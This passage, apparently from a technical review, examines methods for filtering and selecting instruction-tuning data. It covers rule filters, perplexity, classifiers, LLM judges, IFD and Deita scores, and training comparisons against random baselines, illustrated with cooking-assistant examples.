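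A short recipe answer has little in common with a long mathematical proof, so a developer of a cooking model has more reason to follow O'Neill and colleagues' advice to train for about two epochs, and to check instruction-following as well as the loss. Neither study tested duplicate removal, because an extra epoch repeats every example equally, whereas scraped duplicates repeat only some. If ten sites have copied a recipe and the developer trains for three epochs, the model trains on that recipe 30 times and on each uncopied recipe three times. To test the effect of duplicates, a researcher would need to train one model on a clean instruction dataset with a known number of extra copies of some examples, and a second model for the same number of steps without the copies.

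## Tests of automatic quality scores

Quality scores are meant to identify the good examples among those left after removing duplicates. A program can't measure quality directly, so it measures something easier, such as line length or how predictable the wording is. The score is useful only if good examples tend to do well on that measure.

As with other cleaning tools, comparing an automatic quality score with human labels shows whether it is accurate. Scoring the same example again, or after a trivial change of wording, shows whether the score is stable. A stable score can still be inaccurate, as when a program scores recipes by word count. It gives the same result every time, but longer recipes are not necessarily better.

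### Hand-written rules

Henriksson and colleagues describe the usual rules for filtering web text. Some delete a whole document, for example if it has fewer than three sentences. Others delete single lines, such as those that mention "javascript" or contain only numbers.

Rules take little compute and are consistent, but they measure only the form of a text. FineWeb's developers drop a document if at least 67% of its lines have fewer than 30 characters, which catches menus and lists of links well. However, a recipe with ten short ingredient lines and four longer directions has 71% short lines, so the rule would drop it too. Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026) note in *TBDFILTERING* that C4's developers removed lines that don't end in punctuation. That rule would delete the ingredients from a typical recipe and keep the directions. FineWeb's developers chose their threshold through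 extensive manual testing on their own dataset, and someone cleaning recipes would have to repeat the testing on recipes.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. For a text of T tokens it is

PPL = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

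Web filters usually keep text with low perplexity, because garbled scans and strings of keywords are hard to predict. The score depends on the reference model's training data. CCNet, a web-cleaning pipeline from 2020, used models trained on Wikipedia, so its score measures how much a text resembles an encyclopedia. The instruction "Chuck in a splash of milk and give it a good whisk" is more useful to a cook than a paragraph on the history of the pancake, but it would probably score worse.

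A single wrong fact also barely changes a text's perplexity. Suppose a wrong amount of salt lowers the probability of one token in a 150-token recipe from 0.2 to 0.002. This adds 4.6 to the sum of the tokens' negative log-probabilities, or 0.03 to the average, and raises the perplexity by about 3%.

Some selection methods for instruction data keep responses with high perplexity, on the theory that a model learns more from difficult examples. Liu, Zeng and colleagues tried this in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (2023) and found that the examples with high perplexity typically had very short responses. This is probably because the first few tokens of a response are the hardest to predict, and a short response has few later tokens to bring the average down.

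### Trained classifiers and line labels

A trained classifier learns from texts labelled good or bad and estimates the probability that a new text is good. The estimate actually measures how closely the new text resembles the good examples. Yue and colleagues wanted quiz pages, so they trained their classifier on exam problems. It would presumably have given an excellent recipe a low score.

For FinerWeb-10BT, Henriksson and colleagues let GPT-4o mini make up its own labels for low-quality lines. It produced 547, of which 142 occurred only once. Many of the lines with these rare labels were fine, so the team reclassified the labels as clean, along with some others that mostly covered good lines. o1-preview helped sort the remaining 382 labels into eight kinds of low-quality text. The team also found that GPT-4o mini sometimes labelled mild phrases such as "shut up" as toxic.

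Two people then checked the labels on 726 lines. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. On whether a line was clean, kappa was 0.78 for one annotator and 0.67 for the other. If 86% of the lines were clean, as in the full labelled set, chance would produce 76% agreement, and the average kappa of 0.73 would mean agreement on about 94% of lines. That is good, but the annotators saw the model's label and said whether they agreed with it. People are more likely to accept a plausible label than to choose it unprompted, so blind labelling would probably have given a lower kappa.

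GPT-4o mini is too expensive to run on ten billion tokens, so a much smaller model, DeBERTa, was trained to reproduce its labels. It put 81% of test lines in the correct one of the nine categories. Labelling every line clean would be right 86% of the time if the test set had the same share of clean lines as the full labelled set. With that share, the published precision of 0.88 and recall of 0.91 for clean lines would mean that DeBERTa labelled roughly three-quarters of the bad lines clean, which is hard to reconcile with its other scores. The test set may have contained a smaller share of clean lines.

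The DeBERTa classifier also has less context than GPT-4o mini. It gets each line alone, while GPT-4o mini read up to 15 consecutive lines at a time. "Serves 4" is clearly part of a recipe when the surrounding lines are included, but by itself it could be stray page text.

A line filter can remove an advertisement and keep the recipe around it, but how much good text it loses depends on the cut-off. Henriksson and colleagues used two cut-offs, and about 25% of lines score below the stricter one, 0.9. If 14% of lines are low quality, as GPT-4o mini's corrected labels suggest, then the good lines removed at this cut-off make up at least 11% of all lines.

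### LLM judges

An LLM judge can score data without training examples, using only a prompt. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of each response in Alpaca, a set of 52,002 instruction-response pairs, on a scale from 0 to 5. They told it to give the score first and then an explanation. Because a language model generates text in order, the explanation cannot improve the score.

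AlpaGasus kept the 9,229 pairs from the Alpaca dataset that ChatGPT scored at 4.5 or higher. A cut-off of 4.0 would have kept about 39,000. ChatGPT scored in steps of half a point, and about 30,000 pairs, more than half of the dataset, scored exactly 4. The selection therefore depends mostly on whether ChatGPT gives a decent answer 4 or 4.5. If it had given half a point more to one in ten of the pairs that scored 4, the selected set would have grown by about a third.

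Chen and colleagues also applied the same prompt and cut-off to GPT-4's answers to the Alpaca instructions and to Dolly, a dataset of pairs written by people.

| Dataset | Who wrote the responses | Pairs | Scored at least 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model | 52,002 | 18% |
| Dolly | People | about 15,000 | 20% |
| Alpaca with new answers | GPT-4 | about 52,000 | 26% |

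GPT-4 is much better than the other model, so its answers should score higher if the scoring is valid, and they do. But the difference is small, and GPT-4's answers are probably also longer and more detailed, which could raise their scores even if they were no more accurate.

*AlpaGasus* used ChatGPT's ratings to filter Alpaca, which removed 88% of the coding examples and 82% of all examples. This difference is too large to be chance, given that there were 718 coding examples. Either the coding answers were worse than the rest or ChatGPT rated them more strictly. Human ratings of a few hundred examples could show which, but the paper's human study compared the trained models' answers instead.

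### Whether ratings are consistent

In *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024) had three models rate the same 300,000 examples from 0 to 5. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B gave a great many examples a 3, while GPT-4o mini spread its scores more widely. The same cut-off would therefore select very different amounts of data depending on the rater.

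They also show two answers that GPT-4 rated 5 and a person rated lower. One question asked which part of Donald Trump a gunshot injured in 2024, and the answer said nobody had shot him. The person gave this a 1, since the bullet hit his ear. GPT-4 had probably learned from text written before the shooting. The other answer was a sentence about a girl in a canoe. The person gave it a 3 for lack of detail, which is more a matter of taste.

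The reliability of LLM raters also depends on what they are judging. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that panels of LLM raters were highly reliable on fairly objective questions, such as whether two sentences mean the same thing or whether a text is toxic. They were much less reliable on the quality of summaries and open-ended answers, where human raters were still consistent. The pattern was the same on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Rating a training response is usually closer to judging the quality of a summary or open-ended answer.

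Models may also avoid the ends of a scale, where a filter like the one in *AlpaGasus* has its cut-off. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) had models score clinical drawings from 0 to 5. GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4 and to only 22 that deserved a 5. If a filter kept only the drawings GPT-5 scored 5, most of them would deserve a lower score. This result may not apply to recipes, but the same check would be easy to run on text.

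Averaging several ratings of each example from the same model would reduce random variation, but it would not remove a bias that affects every rating, such as a tendency to score long answers higher.

### Correcting the errors of LLM raters

Pang and colleagues propose a way to estimate a rater's errors without human labels. They assume that an example and its two nearest neighbours in embedding space have the same true score, so if the three ratings differ, at least one must be wrong.

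Suppose the only ratings are "good" and "bad", and the rater is wrong 10% of the time, independently for each example. Three neighbours with the same true quality then all get the same rating with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.73. Conversely, 73% agreement implies an error rate of 10%, as long as the rater is right more often than wrong.

With six possible scores, the method estimates a 6 × 6 table called a transition matrix. Each entry gives the probability that an example with true score i receives the rating j:

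T(i, j) = P(rated j | true score i)

The method also estimates how common each true score is. Combined with the rater's estimated error rates, this gives the number of ratings at each score that are probably wrong. Suppose 16% of 100,000 examples are rated 5, but only 10% should be, and the rater correctly gives a 5 to 80% of those. Then only 8,000 of the 16,000 fives are correct. The method takes the 8,000 fives that least match their neighbours' ratings and replaces them with scores based on those ratings.

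By this estimate, most of GPT-4o mini's errors were between adjacent scores, and the two smaller models made more errors. But the estimate depends on errors being independent, and raters tend to make the same mistake on similar texts. If a rater scores every chatty baking answer too high, neighbouring answers will have matching scores and the method will miss the errors.

The correction can also change a rating that was right. The two pancake recipes, one with 12 teaspoons of salt and the other with 1/2, are close neighbours, so a rater that correctly scored them differently would look inconsistent. Pang and colleagues concede that neighbours can differ in correctness, but answer that their scores also cover rarity and informativeness, and that averaging over many neighbours limits the damage. This is a reasonable defence of the method as a general score, but it also means that the corrected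 scores are a poor guide to factual noise. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) reuses the correction, and with it the assumption that close neighbours should have similar scores.

### Deita's complexity and quality scores

When Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT rate examples one at a time, most got similar scores. For Deita, their selection method, they therefore had it compare several versions of each example. They started with 2,000 Alpaca examples and had ChatGPT make each instruction more complex five times in a row, for instance by adding constraints or reasoning steps. ChatGPT then ranked and scored all six versions in a single prompt. They trained a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters to predict these scores, and the resulting complexity scorer is inexpensive to run on a large pool.

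They built the quality scorer in the same way, but with improved responses instead of harder instructions. The final score is the product of the two:

s = q × c

where q is quality and c is complexity.

The quality scorer learned from responses that ChatGPT had revised to be more helpful, relevant, deep, creative and detailed, but not to correct false statements. Most of these revisions make a response longer, so the scorer may have learned partly to give longer responses higher scores. In the weaker of the two data pools, training on the longest responses produced a model about as good as training on the highest-scoring ones.

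Deita scores each turn of a conversation separately and adds up the scores. A chat with six turns that score 2 each gets 12, while a single excellent answer can't get more than the top score for one turn. Ranking versions of the same example also doesn't show how different examples compare. The scorer later has to compare a recipe with a poem, but the best of six poor recipes may have received the same score as the best of six good poems.

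### Instruction-following difficulty

Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) doesn't require a judge's opinion. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, calculate a model's average loss on a response with the instruction and without it, and divide the first by the second:

IFD = L(response | instruction) / L(response)

A low score means that the instruction makes the response much easier to predict, and the method treats this as a sign that the model can already follow the instruction. A score just below 1 means that the instruction hardly helps, so the method counts the pair as difficult and therefore valuable. A score above 1 means that the instruction makes the response harder to predict, and the method discards the pair as mismatched. Before scoring, the model is trained briefly on 1,000 examples so that it has some ability to follow instructions.

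The two invented examples below have the same response, "Some melted butter". The number under each word is the probability that a model might give it, counting each word as one token.

| Instruction | Some | melted | butter | Average loss | IFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 3.38 | |
| Translate "du beurre fondu" into English | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Suggest a topping for pancakes | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 2.42 | 0.72 |

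Both answers are correct, but the second example scores 18 times higher because many other toppings would also have been correct. IFD seems to largely measure how open-ended a request is. Li and colleagues found that the most common requests in Alpaca's top 5% of scores were to write or generate a story, while the most common in the bottom 5% were to rewrite or edit a sentence. They conclude that the score finds tasks that need creativity and deep understanding. For a cooking assistant, though, converting grams to cups may matter more than writing stories.

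A wrong answer can score higher still. Suppose the suggested topping is "Some melted soap", and the model gives "soap" a probability of 0.001 without the instruction and 0.0002 with it. The average loss is 5.37 without the instruction and 5.14 with it, so the IFD is 0.96. Scores just below the cut-off of 1, like this one, are supposed to mark the most valuable examples.

*T-SHIRT* (Fu, Hamman and Dutta, 2025) and *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) define IFD as a ratio of perplexities instead of losses, which can reverse the order of two responses' scores. If the instruction lowers one response's loss from 4 to 3 and another's from 1 to 0.6, the original formula gives 0.75 and 0.60, but the perplexity version gives 0.37 and 0.67. A reported IFD threshold therefore means little without the formula.

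Fu and colleagues also found that many tokens in a response hardly depend on the instruction. For example, "Einstein" is easy to predict after "Albert" in an answer about a famous scientist, whatever the question was. In a version of Alpaca with GPT-4's answers, the instruction changed the log-probability of 22% of tokens by no more than 0.01 when measured with GPT-2, and of about 28% when measured with two newer models. A response made up entirely of such tokens could score 0.99 on the perplexity version of IFD, close to the best possible score, although it would teach the model almost nothing about following instructions.

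The IFD score is also unstable. One instruction asked for the average of four numbers, and replacing "average" with "mean" made the score drop sharply, even though the two versions are equally good training examples. A single example doesn't show how common such changes are.

Their remedy counts only the tokens that depend most on the instruction. It then adds small random changes to the token embeddings, scores each example several times, and ranks examples higher if their scores are high on average and vary little. This addresses unstable scores, but it doesn't help with an example that puts soap on pancakes, because that example could score high every time.

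### Scoring clusters instead of documents

TBDFiltering, the method of Busa-Fekete and colleagues, saves money by rating a sample and applying the result to similar documents. It arranges the documents in a tree, with broad clusters at the top and narrower ones below. Gemini 2.5 Flash rates up to 100 documents from a cluster on a scale of 0 to 5. The method keeps the whole cluster if the average score is high enough and discards it if the average is low enough. Otherwise, it moves down the tree and repeats the process on the smaller clusters. In their experiments, Gemini had to rate less than 10% of the documents.

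They give the error in a cluster's average as roughly 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which looks too optimistic. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2 (one point on the original scale), the 95% margin with 100 ratings is 0.04. A margin of 0.01 would take about 1,500 ratings. Their own mathematical bound is also much wider than 0.01.

The method works only if documents in a cluster are of similar quality. To test this, Busa-Fekete and colleagues measured the entropy of the ratings in each cluster, which is zero if all the ratings are the same and rises as they become more mixed. Entropy was lower in clusters than in a random sample of 10,000 documents, and lowest deep in the tree. Cluster size may explain part of this. Two documents can have at most two different ratings, so a tiny cluster will have low entropy even if its members have nothing in common. A comparison with random groups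 of the same size would show how much the clustering contributes.

The quality ratings also depended heavily on the prompt. One prompt was for rating educational value and the other for rating general usefulness for training a model. They produced very different distributions of ratings, and the researchers set the threshold for keeping a cluster at an average of 1 out of 5 for the educational prompt and 3 for the general one.

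A cluster score can efficiently remove a large group of spam pages. It can't remove one bad recipe from a group of good ones.

### Following cleaning instructions in order

Developers also ask models to carry out several cleaning steps at once and then decide whether to keep the text. The order of the steps can change the result. Suppose a page has 520 characters, 60 of them in an advertisement, and the rule is to drop pages with fewer than 500. The model keeps the page if it checks the length first, but drops it if it deletes the advertisement first, because only 460 characters remain.

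*CDR-Bench* (2026) tests models on 3,462 tasks, such as cleaning web pages and removing personal information. Ordinary programs produce the reference answers. The model has to make the right decision and reproduce the text exactly, apart from blank lines and spaces at the start or end. Each task comes in three phrasings, and a model gets credit if it succeeds with any of them.

| Task | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemma 4 31B |
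|---|---|---|---|
| One edit | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| One keep-or-drop decision | 88% | 74% | 81% |
| Several edits, order not tested | 23% | 22% | 26% |
| Several edits in a given order | 14% | 12% | 8% |
| The same edits, correct in every tested order | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| Keep-or-drop decision before the edits | 62% | 58% | 33% |
| Decision between edits | 25% | 33% | 19% |
| Decision after the edits | 15% | 24% | 14% |

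Strict marking partly explains the low scores for a single edit. Small formatting changes were the most common error in editing tasks, and many would do no harm in training data. The difference in scores between one edit and several is also less certain than it looks, because only 174 tasks test single steps, which gives a margin of error of at least 7 points.

The effect of order is clearer. When models failed on a task with two steps swapped, 59% of their outputs were closer to the result of the usual order and 39% were closer to the result of the requested order. Gemma was the most likely to fall back on the usual order. The fall from early to late decisions is partly because the model has nothing left to edit if the check comes first and rejects the text.

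The models in these results had reasoning turned off, because developers who clean large datasets usually want fast, cheap output. Turning reasoning on added up to 19.6 points in the models tested. Asking GPT-5.4 to write down the state of the text after each step also helped, but the share of cases in which it got every position of the keep-or-drop check right rose only from 9% to 13%.

*CDR-Bench* includes a smaller test with human reference answers, in which one task is to score responses against a rubric. Success was 51 points lower when a model had to get all the scores for a response right than when it gave them one at a time. Some of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that gets each of five scores right 80% of the time, independently, will get all five right only 33% of the time. A developer can avoid ordering errors by leaving the sequence and the length checks to an ordinary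 program and calling the model separately for each step that needs judgement.

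## Training comparisons of filtered, random and complete datasets

Researchers test whether selecting data improves a model by training one model on the selected data and another on a different dataset. What they can conclude depends largely on that second dataset. Early studies mostly compared small selected sets with much larger ones. When later studies added random samples of the same size as the selected sets, much of the apparent benefit of selection disappeared.

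### Small sets that beat large ones

The best-known early case is *LIMA* (2023), which trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples. Its developers chose 750 questions and answers from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow for quality and variety, and wrote the other 250 in a uniform style. The model's answers were generally preferred to those of a same-sized LLaMA model trained on Alpaca, a dataset 52 times as large. *LIMA* also reports that GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred the model's answers to its own 19% of the time.

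LIMA's developers explain the result by arguing that a base model already has the knowledge and only needs to learn the style of an assistant. The result fits that idea, but it is weak evidence about the effect of cleaning. People wrote LIMA's examples and an older OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's, so the two sets differ in almost every respect. A smaller experiment by the same developers is more relevant. ChatGPT gave better ratings to a model trained on filtered Stack Exchange answers than to one trained on unfiltered answers. However, the filter selected for style as well as quality, so the better ratings may not be due to fewer errors.

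AlpaGasus permits a fairer comparison because its 9,229 examples come from Alpaca's 52,002. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to 730 prompts from four test sets, showing it each pair in both orders. The model trained on examples ChatGPT had rated highly beat both the model trained on all of Alpaca and one trained on 9,229 random examples. Three people also compared the larger AlpaGasus and Alpaca models on 160 prompts. They preferred AlpaGasus 63 times and Alpaca 33 times, with 64 ties. If the models were equally good, a split that uneven would occur about three times in a thousand.

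On tests with fixed answers, the advantage nearly vanishes. These are the scores for the 7B models:

| Test | 9,229 random examples | 9,229 selected examples | All 52,002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 31.9% | 33.8% | 33.0% |
| DROP (reading) | 25.9% | 26.0% | 25.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.6% | 12.2% | 11.7% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 36.9% | 38.8% | 40.9% |

The model trained on the selected examples solved one more of HumanEval's 164 problems than the model trained on random examples. The complete dataset gave the best result on MMLU, and it was also best for the 13B model.

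Liu and colleagues similarly reported that models trained on 6,000 examples chosen by Deita performed as well as or better than open models trained on more than ten times as much data. Deita ranks examples by complexity and quality, and skips any that are too similar to one it has already chosen.

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues used a much simpler selection method, picking the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from standard datasets. The resulting models outperformed those trained on the LIMA and AlpaGasus selections when the language models GPT-4 and PaLM-2 were the judges. LLM judges tend to give long answers higher scores, so a selection method can do well with them by teaching a model to write more.

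### Random samples as the baseline

*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested six selection methods on two much larger pools. OpenHermes 2.5 has more than a million examples, and the other pool is 440,000 English conversations from WildChat, a record of real chats with ChatGPT. The researchers used each method to select 10,000 examples and also drew five random sets of the same size. Each score below is the average of six results from five tests of reasoning, mathematics, programming, knowledge and instruction following.

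| Training data | OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B | OpenHermes, Llama 3 8B | WildChat, Qwen2-7B | WildChat, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 52.9 | 43.2 | 52.9 | 43.2 |
| Random, lowest and highest of five | 57.0–59.3 | 51.6–54.0 | 58.5–59.6 | 52.8–54.4 |
| Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) | 55.1 | 48.7 | 57.4 | 53.1 |
| Best of the six methods | 59.6 | 53.5 | 60.5 | 54.6 |
| Whole pool | 59.7 | 57.2 | 61.7 | 54.6 |

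The six methods produced 24 results. Five were better than the best random set, close to the four or so expected if the methods had been choosing at random. Ten were worse than the worst random set, noticeably more than the four or so expected there.

Xia and colleagues also ran a Mann–Whitney significance test for each method, and no p-value was below 0.05. This adds little because, by their description, the test pooled the scores from all the tasks, which range from about 35 for instruction following to over 80 for mathematics. A real improvement of a point or two is too small for the test to detect against that spread. Adding two points to each of the average random scores for OpenHermes and Qwen2-7B would still give a p-value of about 0.2. The position of each method relative to the five random sets is better evidence.

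They suggest that the methods failed because they chose examples that were too alike, whereas a random sample keeps the variety of the pool. To test this, they grouped OpenHermes into clusters and took the highest-scoring examples from each. The weakest method, which picks examples that are hard to predict, improved by 3.2 points with Qwen and 4.9 with Llama. It came close to the average random set but did not beat it.

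The study left out AlpaGasus and Deita because rating a million examples with an outside model costs too much. In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) tested both methods, along with IFD and selection by length. They selected 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples at a time from four pools of 15,000 to 196,000 examples and trained LLaMA-7B on each selection, using three seeds for random selection.

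On AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares two models' answers, only Deita beat random selection in every setting. The scoring corrected for answer length, so longer answers alone don't explain Deita's advantage, which shrank as the budget grew from 5,000 to 10,000 examples. Other methods were erratic. On Dolly, for example, IFD was the best method with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000. With 300 prompts, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is almost 6 percentage points, which could explain some of these reversals.

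The choice of test mattered as much as the choice of method. Random selection came last on MMLU but was competitive when scores were averaged across seven tasks. Scores on AlpacaEval and IFEval were barely related, although both are supposed to measure instruction following.

Diddee and Ippolito also compared the cost of scoring examples with the cost of training on them. For Alpaca, scoring cost about $13 with AlpaGasus, $34 with Deita and $111 with IFD, while training on all 52,000 examples cost $16. A developer who pays for Deita to save on training therefore loses money, unless the scores are useful for several training runs.

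One of their controls suggests that the scores do contain some information. Models trained on random samples of the examples that no method had chosen did worse than the others in most tests. Their replication of AlpaGasus may have been weak, however. They compared its MMLU score of 35.2 with a published 36.9, but Chen and colleagues list 36.9 for random examples and 38.8 for AlpaGasus.

### A method that beat random selection at equal compute

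In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected training data from a pool of 5.8 million examples, the source data for the open model Tülu 2. Their best method, RDS+, needs a few dozen to a few hundred sample questions and answers for each target task. It runs the samples and the whole pool through the model that is to be trained, and averages the model's internal values for each text into an embedding, giving later tokens more weight. It then cycles through the samples, each time adding the pool example with the most similar embedding to the training set.

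The table shows results for Llama 2 7B trained on 326,000 examples:

| Selection | Average of seven tests | AlpacaEval (judged answers) | SQuAD (finding answers in a text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.5 | 33.9 | 81.5 |
| Random, equal numbers from each source | 47.5 | 43.2 | 87.9 |
| IFD | 35.7 | 57.4 | 17.0 |
| Tülu 2 developers' own choice | 49.5 | 54.4 | 86.9 |
| RDS+ | 50.9 | 45.6 | 89.0 |

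IFD had the worst average of all the methods tested but the best AlpacaEval score of any selection in the table, so it would have looked successful in a study that used only judged answers. The random baseline also needs to be strong. Balancing its sources improved it by 3 points, almost as much as the 3.4 points by which RDS+ beat the balanced version.

RDS+ takes a lot of compute because the model must read the entire pool. Ivison and colleagues estimate that training on a token takes about three times as much compute as reading it. They train for two epochs, so training on an example takes about six times as much compute as reading it once. Reading 5.8 million examples therefore takes about as much compute as training on 970,000, if they are equally long. A developer who uses RDS+ to choose 10,000 examples could have trained on 980,000 random ones with the same compute and got a better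 model. RDS+ starts to outperform random selection at equal compute when it selects about 326,000 examples, which is equivalent to training on roughly 1.3 million random ones. With more than a million selected examples, it also beat training on the whole pool.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Pool | Examples chosen | Samples of the target tasks | Compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
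| Chen and colleagues (AlpaGasus) | 52,002 | 9,229 | No | Better, mostly with judges |
| Xia and colleagues | 440,000 and 1 million | 10,000 | No | No consistent gain |
| Diddee and Ippolito | 15,000–196,000 | 1,000–10,000 | No | Only Deita consistently better, on one test |
| Ivison and colleagues | 5.8 million | 10,000–2.5 million | Yes | RDS+ better |

The most important difference between the studies is probably whether the selection method had samples of the target tasks. Two of the studies tested LESS, which looks for training examples whose effect on the model resembles that of given samples. Xia and colleagues wanted a general-purpose model, so they gave LESS 1,000 random examples from the pool as its target. Its selection scored below the worst random set in three of four comparisons. Ivison and colleagues gave LESS samples of the actual tasks, and it beat balanced random selection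 by 2 points.

RDS+ also depends on the samples it is given. Ivison and colleagues tried it with questions from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts unrelated to most of their tests. The average barely changed on the Tülu 2 pool, at 50.4. On the newer Tülu 3 pool it was 67.3, compared with 74.7 for balanced random selection and 76.1 for RDS+ with samples suited to the tests. For a cooking assistant, a developer could write a hundred typical kitchen questions with good answers and use RDS+ to find similar examples. This would probably bring in more recipes and fewer programming exercises, but it would not favour correct recipes over incorrect ones.

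### Subsets of three science datasets

Fan and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B to compare three methods of selecting questions from science datasets, with each method keeping the same number of questions. The first kept the questions to which a larger model gave the longest answers. The second, difficulty selection, had a small model attempt each question 16 times and a larger one grade the attempts from 0 to 10 against the reference answer. It dropped questions that averaged above 9 as too easy and those below 1 as probably defective. The third chose questions at random.

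| Dataset | Size | Subset | Whole dataset | Longest answers | Difficulty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalReasoning | 1,079,000 | 436,000 | 57.44 | 56.69 | 57.17 | 57.41 |
| Nemotron-Science | 447,000 | 173,000 | 56.15 | 56.39 | 57.40 | 56.04 |
| TextbookReasoning | 652,000 | 298,000 | 58.33 | 56.18 | 56.68 | 56.18 |

No subset of TextbookReasoning performed as well as the full dataset, and Fan and colleagues infer that the dataset contains few poor examples. But the subsets may have scored lower because they were smaller. Removing more than half of the dataset at random lowered the score by 2.15 points, so the model was still benefiting from more data, and a selection method would have had to make up that loss before it could show any gain. Difficulty selection scored 0.5 points higher than random selection, which is compatible with the dataset having some poor examples.

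On NaturalReasoning, training on a random 40% of the data worked as well as training on all of it, and neither of the other methods did better. Difficulty selection clearly helped only on Nemotron-Science, where it beat random selection by 1.4 points and the whole dataset by 1.3. Many of that dataset's multiple-choice questions may have been too easy to teach the model anything. Each figure is a single score without a margin of error, so differences of a few tenths of a point are too small to interpret, and even the 1.4-point gain would need to be replicated.

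### Long answers and the response ratio

Sets of 10,000 examples can contain very different amounts of text. Xia and colleagues noticed that WildChat examples average 1,142 tokens and OpenHermes examples 354, so they tried choosing examples by length within clusters. For Llama 3 8B, this beat the average random set by 3.2 points on OpenHermes and 2.2 on WildChat. For Qwen2-7B, the stronger base model, it made almost no difference on OpenHermes and scored 0.6 points lower than random selection on WildChat. Fan and colleagues' longest-answer subsets also did no better than random ones overall.

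Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, removed this problem by fixing the number of tokens. They sorted examples by one measure at a time, split the sorted list into three bins with about the same number of tokens, and trained a separate model on each bin. With four measures, two base models and two datasets, this took 48 runs. The measures were:

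- the total length of the example
- the response ratio, which is the number of tokens in the response divided by the number in the prompt
- semantic density, which is high when the response uses rare words
- alignment, meaning the similarity of the embeddings of prompt and response

The response ratio was the most consistent predictor. Models trained on the bin with the highest ratios had lower perplexity on held-out examples than models trained on the other two bins. Alignment seemed to be a good predictor on the Natural Instructions dataset, but on FLAN the middle alignment bin did best. This seems to be because 49% of FLAN's high-ratio examples were in that bin. When Necula and colleagues removed the high-ratio examples and sorted the rest again, the middle bin lost its advantage. Removing the high-alignment examples hardly affected the results for response ratio.

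Part of the effect arises because the loss is computed only on response tokens. 1,000 tokens of text therefore provide 500 tokens to learn from if the prompt and response are equally long, but only 100 if the prompt is nine times as long as the response. A request for a pancake recipe, answered with the full recipe, has a high ratio of response to prompt. The ratio is very low if the prompt contains the same recipe and the question "Does this contain nuts?", and the response is "No". The second example may still be worth keeping, since a cooking assistant needs to answer such questions correctly.

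The evidence is also preliminary. Necula and colleagues used one random seed and a 10% sample of each dataset, and compared the bins with each other, not with random subsets. An LLM judge found no clear differences between the models' answers; the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. The remaining evidence is perplexity, which can be misleading. During LIMA's training, the model's answers improved while its perplexity on held-out Stack Exchange answers got worse.

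### Newer selection systems

Two systems from 2026 reportedly did much better against random selection. *Agentic Instruction Data Selection* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes DataMaster, which starts from a plain-language request such as "Select mathematical reasoning data". A language model inspects the pool and writes filtering rules. It then weights several measures of how much the target model could learn from an example. Finally, it writes a rubric and grades the remaining candidates. Selecting 10,000 examples costs about $4.

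DataMaster's 10,000-example subsets beat the full pool in 12 of 18 comparisons, which covered six pools in mathematics, medicine and programming, with three models each. The full pools were 2 to 41 times as large. If the subsets and full pools were equally good, the subsets would win 12 or more comparisons about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the subsets are better. It is stronger evidence that 10,000 well-chosen examples can train a model roughly as well as the full pool, which saves a lot of training.

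DataMaster also beat random selection in all 18 settings, by 3.5 to 9.9 points, but the random results are strangely poor. Random selection came last in 16 settings. SuperFiltering, a version of IFD that needs less compute, beat it in all 18, whereas IFD fell below the random average in all four of Xia and colleagues' comparisons. One medical pool has only about 20,000 examples, so a random 10,000 shares about 5,000 examples with any other selection of that size. Yet Llama 3.1 8B scored 52.6 with the random half, between 57.4 and 62.5 with the halves that other methods chose, and 61.4 with the whole pool. Either this pool contains many harmful examples that all the other methods avoid, or something else differed in the random runs. Repeating the random draw several times in each setting would help distinguish these explanations. The comparison between DataMaster and the full pool doesn't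 depend on the random runs.

The other system, QMAC, tries to combine the variety of a random sample with some quality control. According to *Rethinking Data Selection as Distribution Matching on Semantic Manifolds* (2026), it chooses a subset whose embeddings are spread out like those of the whole dataset, and uses a language model's quality scores to avoid clearly bad examples. QMAC beat random selection at every size tested on OpenHermes, a set of ordinary text instructions, and on two sets of reasoning problems, one of them with images. It beat the complete dataset in half of the combinations of model and subset size. Although the OpenHermes release was earlier than the one on which Xia and colleagues' methods had failed, QMAC's results support their view that preserving variety matters.

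### Removing bad examples and ranking good ones

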